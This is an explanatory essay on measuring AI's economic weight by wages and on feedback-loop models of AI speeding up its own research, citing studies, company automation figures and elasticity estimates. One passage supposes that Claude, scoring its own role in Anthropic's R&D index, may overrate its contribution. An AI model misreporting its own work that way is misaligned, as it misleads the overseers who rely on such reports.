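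Their value of 0.3 comes from studies of how readily firms swap machines for workers, not from a direct measurement of how tasks combine. They also label the draft preliminary. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) disputes how far weak links will constrain growth, and predicts growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, against 13 per cent in Jones's fastest scenario. If tasks replace each other more easily than 0.3 implies, automating a small field would raise output by more, and losing one would do less damage.

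### Water, diamonds and the last worker

People need water to live and do not need diamonds, but diamonds cost far more. Economists explain this by scarcity. A price reflects the value of one more unit, and one more litre of water is worth little to someone who already has plenty. The first few litres are worth almost anything, but they sell for the same price as the rest.

The United States has about 19,000 microbiologists, who together earn $1.8 billion a year. A few may be able to identify a new pathogen in time to stop an epidemic, while others improve yoghurt cultures. If employers can hire another microbiologist at the going rate, the wage reflects what the last one hired adds. The $1.8 billion therefore doesn't measure what the country would lose without any microbiologists, or what a malicious group would gain from having one.

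The gap could widen as AI improves. In the model in *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025), wages reflect how scarce a skill is until computing power can do all valuable work. After that, a worker can earn no more than the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work.

If AI could do a microbiologist's work for a few dollars a day, microbiologists with no better-paid work to move to would earn about that much, and their field would make up almost none of total wages. But anyone with a few dollars could buy the skill. Biology's weight in an economic definition would fall just as dangerous knowledge became easier to get, unless the definition used wages from an earlier year, as Karnofsky's and Davidson's do.

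### Harm to others and work that nobody may sell

Hulten's theorem also requires an efficient economy, where prices include every cost and benefit. In practice, prices leave out externalities, which are effects on people who are not party to the deal. For example, a laboratory that studies a dangerous virus does not lower its technicians' wages to account for the risk that an accident could infect people in the next town.

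The error can be very large when the work is meant to do harm. An attacker might earn $100,000 for breaking into a hospital network and cause $50 million of damage. If a wage survey recorded the job at all, the $100,000 would count as useful work. Under Hulten's formula, a tool that doubled the attacker's productivity would raise national output, when in fact it would lower it.

Nobody may lawfully sell a biological weapon, so no employer reports a payroll for making one. Adding the income of criminals such as ransomware gangs to the wage data would still not measure the damage, because a ransom is a transfer of the victim's money and does not include the cost of the disruption. The possible damage needs separate estimates, which the section on biology and cyber offence covers.

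Wages understate the value of protective work for the same reason. A security analyst who finds a flaw in widely used software protects thousands of companies but is usually paid by only one. A laboratory that detects an outbreak early helps people who will never pay it. The 0.23 per cent of wages that goes to information security analysts is therefore a poor measure of the value of defence or the harm done when it fails.

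### Where wage shares still work

For most jobs, these problems are small. An accounts clerk's employer receives most of the benefit of the work and bears most of the cost if it goes wrong. Other clerks are available, and the work doesn't make next year's clerks more productive. Pay is then a fair guide to what one more hour of work is worth.

Wage shares are therefore sound weights for estimating how much ordinary work AI could replace this year, since this is a question about payrolls and can be answered without a theorem.

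If AI doubled the productivity of workers who earn 3 per cent of all wages, or about 2 per cent of GDP, Hulten's formula would put the gain in output at 1.4 per cent. A model in which tasks are poor substitutes for one another would put it at 1 per cent. The two estimates are close because the change is modest. If AI could do half of all paid work at almost no cost, Hulten's formula would give a huge gain, but the other model would limit it to about 50 per cent because people would still have to do the rest.

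## AI research: how a small occupation could speed up all AI progress

Hulten's formula and the weak-link models leave open whether an improvement in one activity leads to further improvements there. Better AI can help researchers find better ways to build AI, and the resulting AI can help them with the next round of research. If each round helps the next enough, AI research could have a very large effect, even though computer and information research scientists earn only 0.05 per cent of American wages.

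People often call this process recursive self-improvement, but they define the term differently. In a note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham write that some use it for any feedback from AI into AI development, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for development that needs no people. Cunningham and eight other economists, whose paper the note introduces, avoid the term. They ask instead when AI progress would keep speeding up with no growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs, and they call this self-sustaining acceleration.

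### Two feedback loops

Algorithmic efficiency doubles when a new method trains a model to the same standard with half the computing power. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that training a model to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, became 700 times more efficient between 2019 and 2026.

Past gains in efficiency affect how hard the next ones are to find, because a discovery may lead to others or use up one of the easy ideas. Cunningham and colleagues call this effect the self-feedback loop. Its strength is the percentage change in the rate of new improvements when efficiency rises by one per cent and research inputs stay the same.

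Suppose a laboratory's efficiency stands at 100 and is rising by 100 points a year. When it reaches 200, it must rise by 200 points a year to keep the same percentage growth. If it rises by only 150, growth has slowed, and the elasticity is about 0.6. If it rises by 250, growth has sped up, and the elasticity is about 1.3. Economists have found elasticities well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, and Cunningham and colleagues cite similar results for software and AI. With only this loop, steady progress requires more and more research effort.

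AI adds a core feedback loop, in which higher efficiency makes models more capable and more capable models help find further gains in efficiency. Progress accelerates by itself if

f + k × r > 1

Here f is the self-feedback elasticity, k is the percentage rise in capability from one per cent more efficiency, and r is the percentage rise in the rate of new improvements from one per cent more capability. We multiply k by r because efficiency raises capability, which then raises the rate of new improvements. The total must exceed 1 because, as in the laboratory example, the growth rate rises only if improvements grow faster than efficiency.

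If f is 0.4, k is 0.5 and r is 0.8, the total is 0.8, and growth slows unless the laboratory adds people or computing power. If better models then raise r to 1.4, the total becomes 1.1 and growth speeds up even without them.

The condition does not include the number of researchers or their pay, and it does not require full automation. In this model, a laboratory could pass the threshold while people still did part of the work. It could also automate all its research and still slow down, if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough. This differs from the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 argument that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably cause an "intelligence explosion".

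### Narrow and broad capabilities

The basic model treats capability as a single quantity. Cunningham and colleagues also give a version with two kinds of capability. Narrow capabilities help find better algorithms, and broad capabilities raise output in the wider economy. The condition for algorithmic efficiency to accelerate keeps the same form, but k and r now refer only to narrow capabilities. Broad capabilities and economic output do not appear in the condition.

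An AI system could therefore become much better at speeding up training code and running experiments, and help build a more efficient successor, without improving at accounting, nursing or sales. Its wage-weighted score would rise by at most 0.3 percentage points on the wide count, while algorithmic efficiency grew faster and faster.

Broad capabilities accelerate too only if

f + k × r + d > 1

where d is the percentage change in k′ when efficiency rises by one per cent, and k′ is the percentage rise in broad capability from one per cent more efficiency. Economists call d a superelasticity. If it is zero, the two kinds of capability accelerate together. It would be negative if, for example, progress in ordinary work ran short of data while progress in optimising algorithms did not.

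If f + k × r is 1.2 and d is −0.3, a doubling of efficiency raises efficiency's growth rate by about 15 per cent, but each gain in efficiency then adds 19 per cent less to broad capabilities. The growth rate of broad capabilities therefore falls by about 7 per cent, so progress slows in ordinary work while it speeds up in AI research.

Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, but they acknowledge that the division is too neat. Skills that are easy to check, including much of mathematics and programming, would probably improve together. A narrow system might also discover a way to learn from very few examples, which would soon help with everything else. The wage-weighted score would then jump, but only after the acceleration had begun.

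AI may also help with only part of AI research. Suppose training uses two processes that each take half of the computing power, and AI makes one of them a hundred times as efficient. Total computing needs fall to 50.5 per cent of their previous level, so overall efficiency roughly doubles and then stalls until someone improves the other process. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind. A spurt could also end because a process reaches its limit. For example, a program that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency.

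### How strong the loop appears to be

Nobody has measured r directly, so Cunningham and colleagues rearranged the condition for the basic model into three quantities that may be easier to estimate:

return to research × research effort per unit of capability × capability per unit of efficiency > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. It already includes the self-feedback loop, because the growth of efficiency reflects how quickly ideas become harder to find. Research effort combines researchers, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI assistants. Each is weighted by its share of the research budget, for the same reason that cleaning's effect on a bakery's output equals its share of the bakery's costs. Researchers' pay therefore enters the calculation as a share of a laboratory's costs.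 Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training a model.

They set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year and, by their estimate, research effort has too. Staff at leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI calculates from a model's results on many tests. The index combines these results with a statistical method called item response theory, according to *Epoch AI*, a short entry in an online wiki. Epoch AI's data imply that multiplying training compute by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points to the index. Cunningham and colleagues assume that multiplying efficiency by the same factor also adds 6.5 points. Doubling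 efficiency would then add 4.5 points, and tripling it would add 7.1.

If the return to research is 1 and the effect of efficiency on capability is 6.5, the product exceeds 1 when each extra index point raises research effort by about 15 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.7, so to meet this condition, moving from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

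The available evidence suggests an effect smaller than 15 per cent a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's effect on engineers' output was not clearly positive. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting that AI had raised their output fourfold. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. At 15 per cent a point, the gain would have been more than ninefold.

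With a figure of 9 per cent, the product is about 0.56, which is too low for self-sustaining acceleration but could still speed up progress a great deal. If hiring raises efficiency by 1 per cent, better AI then adds another 0.56 per cent, then 0.31, then 0.18, and so on. With constant elasticities, the total gain is about 2.3 per cent, including the first 1 per cent.

### Why the estimate is fragile

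The fourfold figure comes from a March 2026 poll described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The company asked 130 employees from its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, compared with having no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought through possible biases and developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Cunningham and colleagues call the figure very likely too high. They add that a gain on people's own tasks overstates the gain in research, since labour is only one input to research.

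The 9 per cent is also an average over a period in which AI's usefulness was probably rising. If the first eight points raised output by only a tenth, the last eight must have raised it a further 3.6-fold to reach the same total. That would be more than 17 per cent a point, enough to pass the threshold.

The return to research is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, and the estimated return depends on which one is used. The table uses their other figures unchanged, including a threefold yearly rise in research effort. Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

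| Yearly growth in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Return to research | Research effort needed per index point | Product if each point adds 9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pre-training of small models | 0.37 | 42% | 0.21 |
| 2.5-fold | Pre-training at the largest scale | 0.83 | 18% | 0.47 |
| 3-fold | Pre-training, used in the paper | 1.00 | 15% | 0.56 |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of training | 1.14 | 13% | 0.64 |
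| 10-fold | All stages of training | 2.10 | 7% | 1.18 |

With tenfold growth, the product passes 1 and the conclusion reverses. But research effort may also have grown faster than threefold, which would bring the product back down. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents (AI systems that write and run code by themselves) had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues left this out because they do not know how large the share was at the start.

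The calculation also doesn't match the narrow-and-broad model. In that model, only skills useful for AI research count, but the calibration uses a general index of test results. An AI could gain a point on that index by improving at something that doesn't help researchers. In their METR note, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

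### What AI companies report

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. They define and collect most of these figures themselves, and most of the figures measure activity rather than the pace of progress.

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its main codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. This share counts only lines that Anthropic can trace to Claude, and some of the remaining lines also come from automatic tools. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

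Anthropic published a broader measure, its R&D Automation Index, in September 2026, using a six-level scale from Epoch AI. The scale goes from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without people. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. AI at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent, and none of the work reached AL5.

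IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic built the index. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records for July 2026 and sorted them into categories, with 378 in the most detailed breakdown. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. If Claude tends to overrate its own contribution, the index will overstate it. The index also doesn't measure how much time AI saves, because a person may still spend hours checking work that Claude led.

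OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, by the company's own measurements, it has an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and decide which results to pursue. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its figures for code and experiments, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

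Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's research staff now get 3.1 working days of agent effort for every eight hours of their own. It also reports that by mid-August the median researcher who used coding agents used more than $600 worth of agent work a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Over 250 working days that comes to $150,000, close to the average wage of an American computer and information research scientist, but wage statistics don't include it.

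These hours are hard to compare with human ones. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* covers Anthropic's report on its whole workforce. By August 2026, agents directed by employees were working six times as many hours as the employees, but the agents spent about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input. If the sixfold figure includes the waiting, agents actively worked only slightly more hours than employees.

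### Faster progress and self-sustaining progress

The best outside evidence on the pace of AI development came in November 2026, when METR concluded from Anthropic's internal data that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, estimates of how its models were progressing and interviews with researchers.

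Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. By his account, METR found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself, and that development could speed up further by default. Anthropic removed details about the causes of the speed-up from the public report, for commercial reasons and to avoid helping others go faster. Outsiders therefore can't separate the effect of AI assistance from that of extra staff and computing power.

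A doubling of pace does not show which side of the threshold a company is on. The mathematician Burtsev explains why in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), using his own model with a threshold of 1. In that model, a company is above the threshold if the research help gained from an improvement outweighs the growing difficulty of finding the next one. More money, people or computing power can speed up progress without changing that balance. A company could also cross the threshold before anyone noticed, because the extra growth starts small and feeds back into research only when a better AI model goes into use.

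Burtsev also shows that looking at one company at a time can mislead. Suppose three laboratories each have a loop of strength 0.7, and each gets a boost of 0.2 from improvements at each of the other two. Each laboratory's own loop is below 1, but their combined loop has a strength of 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.1. Published research, staff who change jobs and shared software could all carry improvements between laboratories.

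### Computing power

Even with unlimited AI researchers, a laboratory needs computing power to test their ideas. If researchers can partly replace experiments by thinking harder, adding more of them will keep speeding up progress. If they can't, experiments become a weak link. Suppose researchers and experiments matter equally and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, the value in the earlier weak-link table. Unlimited researchers with a fixed supply of experiments would then only double research effort.

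The value of this elasticity is one of the main points of dispute about a rapid takeoff, and it is still unknown. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate it in a 2025 paper, using changes in the relative cost of researchers and computing power, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive. They add that researchers don't know whether larger models need larger experiments. If so, a laboratory with a constant supply of experimental compute would gradually fall behind.

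Training compute could also hold back progress. Hans Gundlach and six co-authors found in 2025 that algorithmic efficiency in pre-training had grown about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale, but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Some improvements may therefore be of little use without more computing power. In an extreme version that Cunningham and colleagues give,

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

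where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A to 1,000 then adds nothing, however brilliant the research.

But laboratories may have found methods that suit large models because they were building large models. If computing power stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work at a fixed scale, and automated researchers could do the same. We cannot infer from past growth rates how much they would find.

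A METR experiment from July 2026, which Cunningham and colleagues describe, suggests that AI agents soon run out of easy gains. The agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, as human programmers had also done. Interviews with those programmers implied that each 1 per cent gain in speed cost about $2,500 when humans did the work. The agents found their first gains cheaply, but performance levelled off after they spent a few thousand dollars. The agents' results come from a single run on one task, so they are weak evidence about research in general.

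Political opposition could restrict computing power too. Local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures Cunningham and colleagues take from *The Economist*.

### Data and research judgement

A model can also run short of good material to learn from. Cunningham and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argued in 2025 that most algorithmic progress is progress in data, such as better filtering of text or better training exercises. Laboratories can probably make the gain from filtering only once. Exercises are more promising, because AI can help write them and a computer can check many of the answers. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a study with a more optimistic finding, that most past algorithmic gains let models learn more from existing data.

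Data shortages may be worse for broad capabilities than for narrow ones. A computer can time a piece of training code thousands of times a day, but good examples of how to run a difficult meeting are scarce and hard to score. This is one way AI research could accelerate while most paid work does not.

People still choose most research directions, and Anthropic's tests of whether AI could do this instead had mixed results. The company took 129 moments from research sessions in which a person had gone down an unhelpful path, and asked Claude for a better next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the answers. Anthropic's best model beat the human choice 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. On another 127 moments where the human choice had been strong, models beat it only about 20 per cent of the time.

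Claude does much better when someone else sets the goal. In another Anthropic test, models sped up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends on how much the starting code can be improved and does not carry over to real training.

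AI agents have also run a whole project on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. In a week, two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap between poor and ideal supervision. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

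Usage data show a similar pattern outside AI companies. IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥*, another Chinese report on Anthropic's research, covers 207,000 research sessions with Claude in August and September 2026. Researchers in AI and machine learning make up 1.2 per cent of the world's researchers but accounted for 15.2 per cent of the research sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Scientists across all fields spend 7.1 per cent of their working time developing ideas and hypotheses, but that work made up only 2.1 per cent of the Claude Code sessions.

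How much this matters depends on where AI progress comes from. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, are years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. AI is already good at that work. But if a fifth of research still takes as long as before because it needs judgement, research can never go more than five times as fast, a limit known as Amdahl's law. Anthropic says this is already happening with code review, where human reviewers have become a bottleneck as Claude writes more of the code.

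### Money as a third loop

The models so far hold computing power and data fixed. In practice, better AI brings in money that pays for more of both. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek analysed feedback loops like this in a 2026 working paper for the US National Bureau of Economic Research. Cunningham and colleagues build on their method.

Progress then accelerates if three effects add up to more than 1: the core loop, the effect of extra revenue on training compute and data, and the effect of extra revenue on computing power for experiments and AI researchers. Loops that are each too weak alone can therefore pass the threshold together. If the core loop contributes the estimated 0.56, the other two would have to add more than 0.44. Cunningham and colleagues haven't calibrated this version, and they expect loops through the whole economy to work more slowly.

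Economic output therefore does enter the larger model, which weakens the claim that AI research can accelerate in isolation. But it need not be the output of a whole country. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. Yet revenue at AI companies has roughly tripled each year. A laboratory that sells a very good programming tool can buy more chips long before AI makes much difference to national output.

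## The case that automating ordinary work matters more

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect the money to be made by automating ordinary work to matter more than any feedback loop inside an AI laboratory. They argued this in early 2025 in an Epoch AI essay, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, responding to the heads of the leading AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI had written that AI's effect on scientific progress was likely to "surpass everything else". Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had also said more about cures and discoveries than about everyday jobs.

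Erdil and Barnett argue that research accounts for little economic growth, that automated AI researchers would soon run short of computing power for experiments, and that research jobs need so many skills that AI will learn most other jobs first. If they are right, AI will automate jobs that make up a large part of the wage bill before it can run its own research. A wage-weighted score would then rise well before any runaway progress in AI, so an economic definition of AGI would give useful warning.

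### Research and economic growth

Erdil and Barnett accept that using AI to automate all research, and nothing else, would add at least a few percentage points a year to economic growth, but they deny that research would be the most valuable use of that AI.

Between 1988 and 2022, American output per hour of work grew by about 1.9 per cent a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes about 0.2 percentage points of this to research by private firms. Using a 2023 study by Fieldhouse and Mertens, Erdil and Barnett estimate that public research contributed about the same amount. Together, private and public research account for about 0.4 points, or a fifth of the growth. About half came from capital deepening (more and better equipment per worker). The rest came from sources such as better management, experience on the job and the spread of known methods.

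The United States invests about $5 trillion a year in capital and $1 trillion in private research, and capital has contributed about five times as much to productivity growth as private research has.

Erdil and Barnett estimate that 1 per cent more labour raises American output by about 0.6 per cent, roughly five times the effect of 1 per cent more research. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. They conclude that automating the work employers now spend the most on would create the most economic value. Reinvesting the extra output might then raise growth to ten times today's rate or more.

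Hulten's theorem supports this kind of wage-share reasoning. AI research receives 0.31 per cent of American wages on the wide count, so the same reasoning would give labour as a whole more than 300 times as much weight.

Erdil and Barnett also consider the more generous assumption that research causes all the growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. Published estimates would then imply that 1 per cent more research spending raises output by about 0.3 per cent, which is still only half the effect of 1 per cent more labour.

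Soon after the essay appeared, Fortune reported that Erdil and Barnett would join Mechanize, a start-up, with Tamay Besiroglu, who had co-founded Epoch AI in 2022. Mechanize sells AI laboratories simulated work tasks with automatic grading to use in training, and its long-term goal is to automate all valuable work. In *Announcing Mechanize Inc*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) measured their market by wages, at about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. They therefore gain if laboratories concentrate on ordinary work, as the essay recommends.

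In a later essay, *Medical AI isn’t the bottleneck to medical progress*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) apply the argument to medicine. They claim that medicine advances slowly mainly because the world economy is too small. No amount of medical research could have produced MRI scanners in 1925, because the scanners need liquid helium, sensitive radio electronics and cheap computers, which other industries developed later. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, but few patients received it until the 1940s, when wartime investment made it possible to grow the mould in bulk.

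These arguments concern economic value and do not settle how fast AI itself will improve or how likely a catastrophe is. Software for training AI became about three times as efficient each year, while research as a whole added less than half a percentage point a year to American productivity, so an average over all research is a poor guide to AI research. The growth record also reflects only research done by people, and productivity figures leave out the chance that someone will use AI to make a weapon.

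The history of penicillin is a poor guide to AI research too. A better training method runs on chips that laboratories already own, so it needs no new industry. Erdil and Barnett rightly say that companies lose much of the benefit of research when others copy it, which weakens the incentive to automate research. But an AI laboratory can keep a training method secret for some time and use it in its next model. A government in conflict with a rival might also use its best AI systems for chip design or cyber defence, even if automating shops would add more to national output.

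### Automated researchers without more computing power

If AI progress depended only on researchers' effort, Erdil and Barnett would give about even odds to a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps improving its own software faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. But they think research also needs data from experiments. Across the kinds of software they studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in computing power for experiments and the fastest progress, each about three- to fourfold a year.

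How soon a shortage of experiments would end the acceleration depends on how readily extra thinking can replace them, which is measured by the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is below 1, progress has a maximum speed, however many researchers a laboratory adds. Erdil and Barnett knew of no good estimate for AI research, so they took 0.7 from Oberfield and Raval's 2014 study of labour and capital in American manufacturing. At that value, they write, the acceleration would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

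They do not show the calculation, but a simple model gives a similar result. Suppose AI does all the thinking, and thinking and experiments matter equally at the start. The number of experiments stays fixed, while the number of automated researchers rises in step with efficiency. One per cent more efficiency then raises research effort by

1 / (1 + x^((1 − σ)/σ)) per cent

where x is efficiency as a multiple of its starting level and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If σ is 0.7, this comes to 0.5 per cent at the start, 0.33 after a fivefold gain and 0.27 after a tenfold gain.

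Progress keeps speeding up only while this figure, multiplied by the return to research, exceeds 1. The return would have to be above 2 for the acceleration to begin and about 3.7 for it to last until a tenfold gain. The estimates in the previous section ran from 0.37 to 2.10, and at 0.7 the acceleration would hardly start.

The result depends heavily on the borrowed elasticity of 0.7. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a reply from another research organisation, uses each elasticity, σ, to calculate how many times faster AI software could improve if a laboratory had unlimited researchers but no more computing power than today. If thinking and experiments matter equally, the maximum speed-up is 2^(σ/(1 − σ)).

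| Elasticity of substitution | Maximum pace of software progress, compared with today |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 5 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | about 100 times |
| 0.91 | about 1,000 times |
| 1 or more | no limit |

Forethought reports that economists' estimates of the elasticity of substitution in other industries run from about 0.45 to 0.87. If the elasticity for AI research were 0.7, trillions of the best possible researchers would make AI software improve only five times as fast as today. Forethought finds any limit below ten times today's pace implausible, and thinks the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1.

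Economists usually estimate these elasticities from cases where the ratio of workers to machines changes by a factor of about two. Automated researchers could change it by a factor of thousands. The estimates also capture the effect of more workers but not of better ones. In a survey that Forethought cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as the best one there, and their median guess was six times. Researchers also have options that a washing-machine factory lacks, such as testing an idea at a small scale first.

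Forethought also objects that if better algorithms make AI software twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. In the simple model above, research effort would then rise by 1 per cent for every 1 per cent gain in efficiency, instead of by a shrinking fraction. A return to research just above 1 would be enough to keep progress accelerating.

A sceptic can answer that the useful experiments are those close in size to the largest models, and that these experiments need more computing power as the models grow. Forethought replies that the number of such experiments the world can run has kept falling over the past ten years, yet progress has not slowed. It gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, could rise 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.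 Forethought calls the analysis a rough note, and even the top of its range makes such a rise less likely than not.

The elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers could settle much of this, but the one attempt to measure it for AI research gave two opposite answers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. This gave one estimate of 2.58, which means the two replace each other easily.

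Whitfill and Wu then allowed for the growth of the largest models, which increases the computing power each full-scale experiment needs. The estimate fell to −0.10, which is effectively zero and implies that no amount of thinking can replace an experiment. The data are also weak, because Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training every year. A different constant ratio would not change the estimates, but a ratio that drifted over time would distort both.

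In the newest simulation, Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), progress accelerates by itself in 49 per cent of cases. Erdil and Barnett had also given such acceleration about even odds if effort were all that mattered. Tadepalli's model deliberately omits limits on computing power for experiments and training, so it does not settle whether the need for experiments would prevent the acceleration. In the model, the rate at which algorithms improve accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs combined. Progress accelerates by itself in none of the cases in the slowest fifth for algorithmic improvement and in 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth.

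### The skills that research jobs need

Erdil and Barnett also reject the argument that AI will automate science first because science is mostly reasoning. O\*NET, the American database of occupations, lists 14 tasks for medical scientists. They asked whether each could be done with abstract reasoning alone, meaning work with language, logic or mathematics, such as writing reports or code.

Erdil and Barnett judged that 6 of the 14 tasks passed this test, including writing journal articles and teaching medical procedures. The other 8 include handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and operating electron microscopes. Only one of the five most important tasks passed. Weighting the tasks by O\*NET's importance scores only lowers the share that passed from 43 to 40 per cent. They then had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, classify the tasks of 12 research occupations, and found that much of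 the work needed physical presence or skilled use of a computer.

AI that could do a whole research job would therefore have to operate software, work with colleagues, keep long projects on course and handle equipment. Erdil and Barnett argue that a system with these skills could already do most routine jobs, so companies would have automated many of those jobs by then. They expect takeoff to be "diffuse and salient", with automation spreading across many industries and displacing so many workers that everyone would notice. They also expect public opinion about AI to shift long before AI cures diseases or produces explosive growth.

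The medical scientist is a strong example against automating all of science early, but counting only 6 of the job's 14 tasks as reasoning is a judgement. The 8 excluded tasks include planning studies, developing research methods and studying how the body works, which all involve a good deal of reasoning. Counting those three as reasoning would raise the total to 9.

The example fits AI research much less well, because people do nearly all of that work on computers. Epoch AI's 2026 list of AI research tasks includes watching training runs, keeping clusters of chips healthy and keeping customer services stable. Someone may have to replace a faulty chip by hand, but a laboratory can hire a technician for that. Epoch AI does partly support Erdil and Barnett, noting that training a small model is far easier than coordinating five projects at once, across a million lines of code and with no clear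 measure of success.

However, a rapid acceleration may not need AI that can do the whole job. Epoch AI says an intelligence explosion could begin well before full automation, depending on the definition. Even if AI never automates all of AI research, as Tadepalli assumes, progress can still accelerate if the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks quickly enough.

In Tadepalli's model, people move to the tasks that AI cannot do, which raises the limit on total research effort. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, the limit as a multiple of what people could do alone is

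(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where σ now measures how readily one research task replaces another. At Tadepalli's value of 0.61, the limit is about 6 times when AI can do half the tasks and about 62 times when it can do four fifths. Reaching the limit would take far more computing power than laboratories have, so these are ceilings and not forecasts. They do show that AI could speed up research greatly while people still had jobs in it.

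### The order of automation in 2026

So far, AI laboratories have adopted AI much faster than other employers. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's new code. In a Census Bureau survey that July, only 22 per cent of American firms said they used AI, up from 18 per cent eight months earlier. The two figures measure different things, but the comparison understates the gap because the survey counts a firm as a user even if AI does very little of its work.

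The effects outside AI companies are also small. Most executives in the survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite had seen no effect from AI so far. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent over the next three years. Changes of that size would not be the waves of disruptive automation that Erdil and Barnett expect before AI transforms science.

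Erdil and Barnett can fairly answer that they were describing the automation of whole jobs. In *How to fully automate software engineering* (May 2025), Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu predicted that AI would soon write the vast majority of code without eliminating most programming jobs. They compared AI to compilers, which translate a programmer's instructions into machine code. Compilers already produce nearly all machine code, yet the number of software engineers has grown over the past 25 years. Erdil and colleagues expect engineers to spend more time on planning, testing and coordination, and think AI may start automating their profession earlier than most office work but finish later.

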